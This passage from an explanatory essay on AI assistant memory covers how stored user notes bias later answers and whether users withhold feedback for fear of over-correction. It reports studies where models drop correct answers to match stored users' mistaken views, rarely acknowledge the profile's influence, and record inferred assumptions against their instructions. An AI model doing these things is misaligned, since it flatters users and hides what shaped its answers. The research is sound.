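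GPT-5.2 answered 87 per cent of one set of questions correctly with no profile, 91 per cent after an objection, but only 49 per cent with a contrary profile. The equivalent figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 83, 71 and 24 per cent. Neutral text made little difference, so the lower scores came from the content of the profiles, not just the added text. In a harder test, where models had to find the documents themselves and received the profile through a software tool, the four GPT and Claude models acknowledged the profile's influence in at most 4 per cent of cases.

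An open objection and a stored preference may therefore affect a model quite differently. The assistant might have stood by its verdict when the novelist first called it harsh, then softened it months later because of a stored note she couldn't see. The finance experiment applied much stronger pressure, because the researchers wrote every profile to contradict the right answer. The models were also doing an analyst's work rather than criticising an analyst's draft.

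Using another model to remove biased information from the profile beforehand recovered some of the lost accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 49 to 67 per cent and Gemini from 24 to 61, though neither returned to its original score. The filter sometimes missed preferences because they were so technical. A note about gentle feedback would be hard to filter for a different reason, since it includes a legitimate preference about tone that the filter should keep.

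### Storing the correction with the complaint

In the finance experiment, the researchers wrote the misleading profiles themselves. Bensal and colleagues, also at Writer, showed that a memory system can produce a misleading note from an ordinary conversation by keeping the user's mistaken belief but dropping the assistant's objections.

The researchers also varied how the assistant in the conversation responded. When it supported the user's mistaken view of a moral question, a later model using Mem0's notes switched from the right answer to that view 43.7 per cent of the time. When it argued against the user, the rate was almost the same, at 42.1 per cent. With Zep, which records more of the assistant's side, arguing back reduced the rate from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent.

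The novelist's note has the same gap. It records that she disliked the criticism but not that the middle third was dull. An assistant reading her second draft learns from the note only how she reacted, so it can't check whether she fixed the problem.

Bensal and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the assistant's side of the conversation. The first labelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would take notes on them too. The second replaced the separate notes with a short prose summary that recorded who had said what. For comparison, they tried warning the model that memories might contain opinions or mistakes. The table shows how often models adopted the user's mistake and how many questions about past conversations they answered correctly.

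| Method | Mistake adopted, moral questions | Mistake adopted, science and medicine | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0's usual notes | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Usual notes with a warning | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes on both sides | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as the usual notes, so they didn't succeed by including more text. Both methods that kept the assistant's side of the conversation also improved recall slightly, while the warning reduced it. But when models had the whole conversation and no memory system, they adopted the user's mistake on only 6.1 per cent of moral questions, so even the summaries lost something that helped models avoid the mistake.

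Neither method is ready for everyday use. Labelling the assistant's messages as the user's makes the system attribute both views to the user, so the novelist might appear to think the middle third of her novel is both fine and dull. The summaries cannot reconcile old information with new, and the researchers expect them to get worse as conversations accumulate. They suggest a system that keeps both positions and records who held each.

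The tests used moral, scientific and medical questions that had accepted answers, and nobody has shown that the methods would keep criticism of a novel honest. The methods still suggest what a better note might contain: "Called the feedback harsh after hearing that the middle third was dull and the heroine lacked a motive. Didn't say whether she disagreed." An assistant with this note could word its criticism of the second draft more kindly and still check whether either fault remained.

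The user's later reaction also belongs in the note. When users in the experiment accepted the assistant's correction, models using Mem0 later adopted the mistake 6.9 per cent of the time, down from 42.1 per cent. If the novelist admitted the next morning that the middle third did drag, that would be more useful to store than her first reaction.

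## Do users hold back to avoid misleading the assistant?

The user who got her boiler instructions as three paragraphs of prose may work out that four irritable words can change an assistant's answers weeks later. If the assistant later opens a reply with a joke that falls flat, she might start to type "Spare me the jokes" and then delete it, because on other days she likes the jokes. This is self-censorship, which here means withholding a remark because of what the assistant may do with it.

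The proposed explanation is that a user sees an assistant over-apply one remark, concludes that every remark has lasting effects, and stops making casual ones. People do notice single requests turning into lasting preferences. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter recalls once asking for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has remembered ever since that the reporter doesn't like them. But the article gives this as an example of how memory works, not as a reason to say less, and notes that users can tell ChatGPT "Don't remember this".

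Holding back can be a sensible choice. Suppose a user has a complaint that applies only to the reply in front of her. Let g be what she gains if the assistant fixes that reply, q the probability that it will over-apply her complaint, n the number of later replies this would affect, and h the harm to each. She gains by speaking up only if

g > q × n × h

Suppose, with invented numbers, that g is 1, n is 20 and h is 0.2, so the right-hand side is 4q. If she thinks the chance of over-application is 10 per cent, the expected harm is 0.4, which is less than g, so she should complain. If the boiler answer raises her estimate to 50 per cent, the expected harm is 2, which is more than g, so she should keep quiet. Her estimate may be wrong, so after one bad experience she might say nothing to an assistant that would have handled her complaint well.

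### Silence for privacy

People also withhold information from assistants because they don't want a company to hold it or other people to see it. They may fear that the assistant will understand them correctly, whereas a user who censors herself in the sense used here fears that it will draw the wrong conclusion. She may not care who knows that she dislikes a list.

The remedies differ too. Promising a user that no employee will read her chats doesn't stop the assistant from writing her boiler instructions as prose, and someone who wants no record of her drinking won't be reassured by a promise to apply each remark narrowly.

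People may want an AI to forget the same conversation because they worry about privacy or because they worry about misleading the assistant. In a task from *What should AI forget?* (2026), participants ask an AI how to talk to a partner who keeps cancelling plans, and imagine that they would rather it didn't store the conversation. One person might fear a leak, while another might fear that the assistant will treat the relationship as troubled whenever they ask for weekend ideas. The researchers also ask people who have wanted an AI to forget something why they didn't want it kept, which is necessary to tell these motives apart. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) instead examines how people weigh privacy against the usefulness of ChatGPT's memory and how they protect themselves. If they withhold facts to protect their privacy, that is not evidence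 that they fear misleading the assistant.

Some users who worry about misleading results control what context the assistant uses rather than hold back what they say. In Every's *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT's Memory*, the writer wants answers based only on context they have chosen, because anything from past chats could affect the results unpredictably. They compare this to Spotify, which recommends both Rage Against the Machine and the soundtrack of *KPop Demon Hunters* because their six-year-old daughter shares the account. One of the companion users Guo and colleagues interviewed started a new conversation to keep an earlier personal issue out of a new task.

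### Evidence from recommender systems

The most detailed evidence that people adjust their reactions to suit an algorithm comes from a music experiment. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish two kinds of user. A naive user chooses the reaction B to each item Z that gives her the highest payoff, U(Z, B), there and then. A strategic user chooses her reactions to maximise the expected total over T items,

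U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

because she believes that each reaction affects which items come later. She might enjoy a cat video but skip it, for example, because she expects that watching it would bring her nothing but cats.

To test whether people behave strategically, the researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people. They excluded some for technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour, which left 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random, so the researchers could vary what people believed about the algorithm without changing what they heard.

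The researchers told half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing. Participants who had been told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time.

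People who expected recommendations also used controls such as pause more, though nobody had told them that the algorithm tracked these, so they were probably not just trying to please the researchers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that feedback depends on what people think a system will do with it.

On average, people who expected personalised recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, so the study doesn't show that people hold back when they expect consequences. The group that gave fewer had heard that the algorithm tracked something else, so they had reason to think that pressing the buttons was pointless rather than risky. The average could still hide some individuals who held back.

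The evidence that users hold back comes from a survey after the experiment. Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47 per cent of participants as adapting their behaviour to influence later recommendations, 28 per cent as not doing so and 25 per cent as ambiguous. These shares varied widely between sessions, with standard deviations of 16 to 21 percentage points. The question was also leading, since it gave the example of avoiding an advertisement for fear of seeing many more like it.

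The 47 per cent includes people who gave extra feedback as well as people who withheld it. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Cen and colleagues don't report how many people held back, but some answers describe it. One person sometimes doesn't give a thumbs-up to a song they like, because they may like only one type of song by that artist and don't want a feed full of similar ones. Another wrote that "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow". A third tries to be "purposefully unpredictable" on YouTube by liking things they dislike, disliking things they like, and sometimes leaving the room while a video plays.

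In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people about services such as Amazon, Netflix and Spotify. Some avoided casual searches and clicks that would give the system a false idea of their interests. One participant, who had no cat, gave the example of avoiding a search for cat food on a friend's behalf. A few participants had received a run of similar suggestions after watching one video or buying one item, the kind of experience that supposedly leads to self-censorship, but the paper doesn't show that they were the ones who became more careful. Most of the 40 did nothing about unwanted recommendations. Ghori and colleagues recruited all of them on Reddit, where users are probably more technically minded than average.

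Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, studied ordinary actions that people take deliberately to influence a feed. They interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, most of them aged 18 to 25. Twenty ignored or swiped past posts for this purpose, and 19 searched for something new. Several had searched for information they needed only once and then found their feeds full of it. One watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, got so many about AI that he stopped using the app for a while, and found fewer of them when he returned.

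When Li and colleagues asked participants about their aims, 23 wanted more relevant posts, 18 wanted more variety and only two wanted to protect their privacy, although many disliked being monitored. People evidently manage their feedback for reasons other than privacy. But these counts may understate how much privacy matters, because the researchers were looking for ways of giving feedback, and someone worried about privacy may give less of it.

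The people who came closest to self-censorship in this study chose a weak signal over a strong one. To protect other users, one swiped past posts that didn't interest her instead of pressing "Not interested". She thought that if many people pressed the button, the posts might not reach those who needed them. By contrast, another participant believed that the platform adjusted only after repeated feedback, which is a reason to exaggerate a dislike.

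### From a feed to a conversation

A thumbs-up on a song that is already playing mostly affects later songs, so a listener loses almost nothing by withholding it. But the user who received fourteen bullet points would have had to read them if she had said nothing. In the inequality above, g is often close to zero in a music app and much larger in a conversation, so people should be more willing to give feedback to an assistant.

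Assistant users can also say when their feedback applies, which a listener giving a song a thumbs-up can't do. A user who says "no list this time" reduces the risk that the assistant will over-apply the complaint, without having to withhold it. This works only if the assistant records the limit along with the complaint.

People may also find it harder to learn caution from an assistant than from a video feed. Someone who watches two videos about AI and then sees a feed full of them can easily guess the cause. The boiler answer came weeks after the complaint and was about a different subject, so the user may have blamed it on a poor model. Users who don't notice that a remark has affected an answer have no reason to censor their next remark.

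Conversation could make self-censorship worse in other ways. People reveal far more by talking to an assistant than by pressing buttons, including jokes, grumbles and half-formed opinions, and they can't easily tell which of these it will keep. Avoiding every remark that might mislead it would mean watching almost everything they typed. A few visible mistakes might therefore affect their behaviour more than the same number in a music app, but the recommender studies can't show whether this happens.

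### Chatbots that promise to remember or forget

A better test would change what people believe about a chatbot's memory and see what they tell it. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) did this with 127 Americans. The chatbot told 63 of them that it was a "friendly stranger" that would forget the conversation, and the other 64 that it was a "friendly companion" that would remember and get to know them. Each person had two short conversations about a day apart, one about loneliness and relationships and the other about hobbies and tastes, in random order.

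When the conversation about loneliness came first, people rated their comfort at about 5.9 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.2 with the companion. The difference was not significant when that conversation came second. Several people who talked with the companion said that starting with easy subjects such as books and music had helped them open up.

The conversation about tastes is closer to a remark about lists, and in it the chatbot's promise to remember made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt. One participant asked what risk there could be in the world knowing which book they liked. The chatbot's description also had no significant effect on how honest people said they had been or how much they wrote, though they averaged 84 words with the stranger and 71 with the companion. If people had been afraid to reveal their tastes to a chatbot that remembers, these results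 might have shown some sign of it.

But nothing in the experiment gave participants reason to be afraid. The chatbot never read too much into a single answer, and participants were answering its questions, not deciding whether to complain about its behaviour. The stranger also promised not to judge, so the extra comfort may not have come from forgetting alone.

*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over five days of conversations with models that used either summaries of earlier chats, answers to a survey, or no personal information. People in all three groups reported disclosing about as much, but they may have actually revealed more personal details to the model that used chat summaries. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people were censoring themselves.

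Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, suggest how memory might have this effect. They ran conversations between assistants and 300 simulated users, each with 24 personal attributes, such as age, occupation and health insurance, taken from a real American census record. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and four other models took turns as the assistant. Each user had 80 sessions with the assistant, which either had or lacked access to summaries of the earlier sessions.

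Users' opening messages revealed an attribute outright about equally often whether or not the assistant had memory. After the assistant had replied, 18.5 per cent of users' messages did so with memory and 12.1 per cent without. With memory, the assistant often took something from an earlier session for granted. For example, a user mentioned changing shifts, and the assistant later assumed that they worked shifts. The user confirmed this and added a detail, which also went into the record.

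These results can't rule out that users censor themselves. The simulated users were language models playing a part, and the study didn't test whether an embarrassing mistake by the assistant would make them more guarded. The attributes were also facts about people's lives, not reactions to replies. A pilot with eight real people had similar results. The researchers told participants not to state their attributes, yet the model newly inferred more attributes for every participant when memory was on.

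The simulation is more informative about what happens when a user lets a mistake pass. Users usually neither confirmed nor corrected the assistant's assumptions about them. The summarising model sometimes recorded these assumptions anyway, although it had instructions to include only what the user had said. Wrong assumptions could then return in later sessions and become entrenched. For example, if an assistant began a reply with "Since you prefer prose" and the user didn't correct it, to avoid causing more trouble, its notes might record the preference as though she had confirmed it.

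Openly refusing to discuss a subject didn't solve the problem. In a version of the simulation where users were not allowed to state their attributes, the model's next guess after a refusal tended to move towards the more sensitive answer, such as having no health insurance. Its guesses therefore became more accurate for uninsured users but less accurate for insured ones. Telling the assistant not to state or presume personal attributes unless the user raised them worked much better. It reduced what the model could infer to about the level without memory, while keeping most of the improvement in reply quality.

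### A plausible but untested claim

No study appears to have directly examined whether people withhold reactions from an assistant for fear that it will over-correct. Researchers have mostly studied how much people reveal about themselves. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), for instance, measured how comfortable 24 students felt disclosing things to a voice assistant over ten daily sessions. A student could be comfortable talking about her family and still avoid saying that a joke annoyed her.

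The studies of chatbots with memory provide little evidence that users hold back to avoid misleading the chatbot. The hypothesis is still plausible, because people withhold likes and searches to avoid misleading recommender systems, and some assistants give users similar reasons for caution.

A fall in the number of remarks wouldn't by itself confirm the hypothesis. Three of the 12 people Danisan interviewed said less to a chatbot after it had forgotten something, so they held back for the opposite reason. Kaneko and colleagues' simulated users typed fewer words when the assistant had memory, perhaps because they had less to explain.

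Researchers could have an assistant visibly over-apply a remark for some participants but not for others, then give everyone the same irritating replies and count the complaints. They could also promise some participants that nobody would read their chats, and others that each remark would affect only the current reply. If only the second promise made people complain again, privacy was not what had kept them quiet.

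### Withholding an opinion on purpose

Some experts already advise users to hold back. In September 2026, The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, warned researchers that a personalised assistant may learn to choose evidence and counterarguments that suit their views. Its first recommendation was to "withhold the preferred answer". It advised researchers to ask the question without revealing which theory or result they favour, then disclose their preference and ask whether and why the analysis changes.

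Withholding your opinion at first is a good way to get an independent one. A historian who thinks a letter is a forgery will learn more by first asking an assistant to assess it than by asking for signs of forgery. The main danger here is sycophancy rather than overfitting to a remark, because the assistant might understand her opinion perfectly and still give it too much weight.

The method is also harder to use with an assistant that has memory. Once the historian reveals her opinion, the assistant may store it, so her next question about the letter would no longer be neutral. The article therefore suggests asking the same question in a personalised account and a temporary chat, and regularly checking whether the system now treats a past opinion as fact, which is a lot of work for someone who only wants help with a letter.

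The writers, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, accept that researchers can't bear all the responsibility. They want systems to keep preferences about tone, length and format visibly separate from a user's beliefs and past conclusions. That would make it safer for the historian to state an opinion, but it wouldn't protect the user who complained about lists, because her complaint was about format.

### What the assistant fails to learn

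If users do hold back, the assistant has less evidence with which to correct its mistakes. In the earlier calculation about lists, one complaint raised the probability of a stable dislike from 0.20 to 0.60, and two further lists without a complaint lowered it to 0.23. Now suppose that everyone suppresses half their complaints, so that the complaint rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 for people with the dislike and from 0.1 to 0.05 for everyone else. After one complaint, the probability is

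(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60

This is the same as before, because both rates have fallen by half. After two more lists without a complaint, it is

(0.60 × 0.7 × 0.7) / (0.60 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.294 / 0.655 ≈ 0.45

Silence is now weaker evidence of what the user thinks, so a mistaken belief lasts longer. The probability that the user dislikes lists would fall to about 0.25 after five lists without a complaint, instead of two. Real preferences would also take longer to detect, because a user who dislikes lists would first complain after an average of 3.3 lists, up from 1.7.

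The assistant can make this adjustment only if it has information that people are holding back. If it still uses the old rates, two silent replies will lower its estimate of the probability that the user dislikes lists to 0.23, when the evidence supports lowering it only to 0.45. It would then conclude too quickly that a user who dislikes lists doesn't mind them.

The damage also depends on who goes quiet. The table compares four possibilities, with invented rates throughout.

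| Who suppresses half their complaints | Probability of a stable dislike after one complaint | After two more lists without a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Everyone | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Only people without the dislike | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Only people with the dislike | 0.43 | 0.31 |

If users kept quiet about passing irritations but still mentioned lasting dislikes, their complaints would be better evidence of their stable preferences. An assistant that treats every complaint as a lasting preference would then make fewer mistakes. But users would also have to put up with bad replies that one casual complaint could have fixed.

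If the people who have the dislike are the ones who stop complaining, each complaint is weaker evidence of it. They might stop because they have already complained once and seen the assistant take it too far. The user with the boiler is in a similar position. Saying "I wanted numbered steps for this" would correct the assistant's mistake, but she may not say it for fear that every later answer, including the next one about a job, will be a numbered list.
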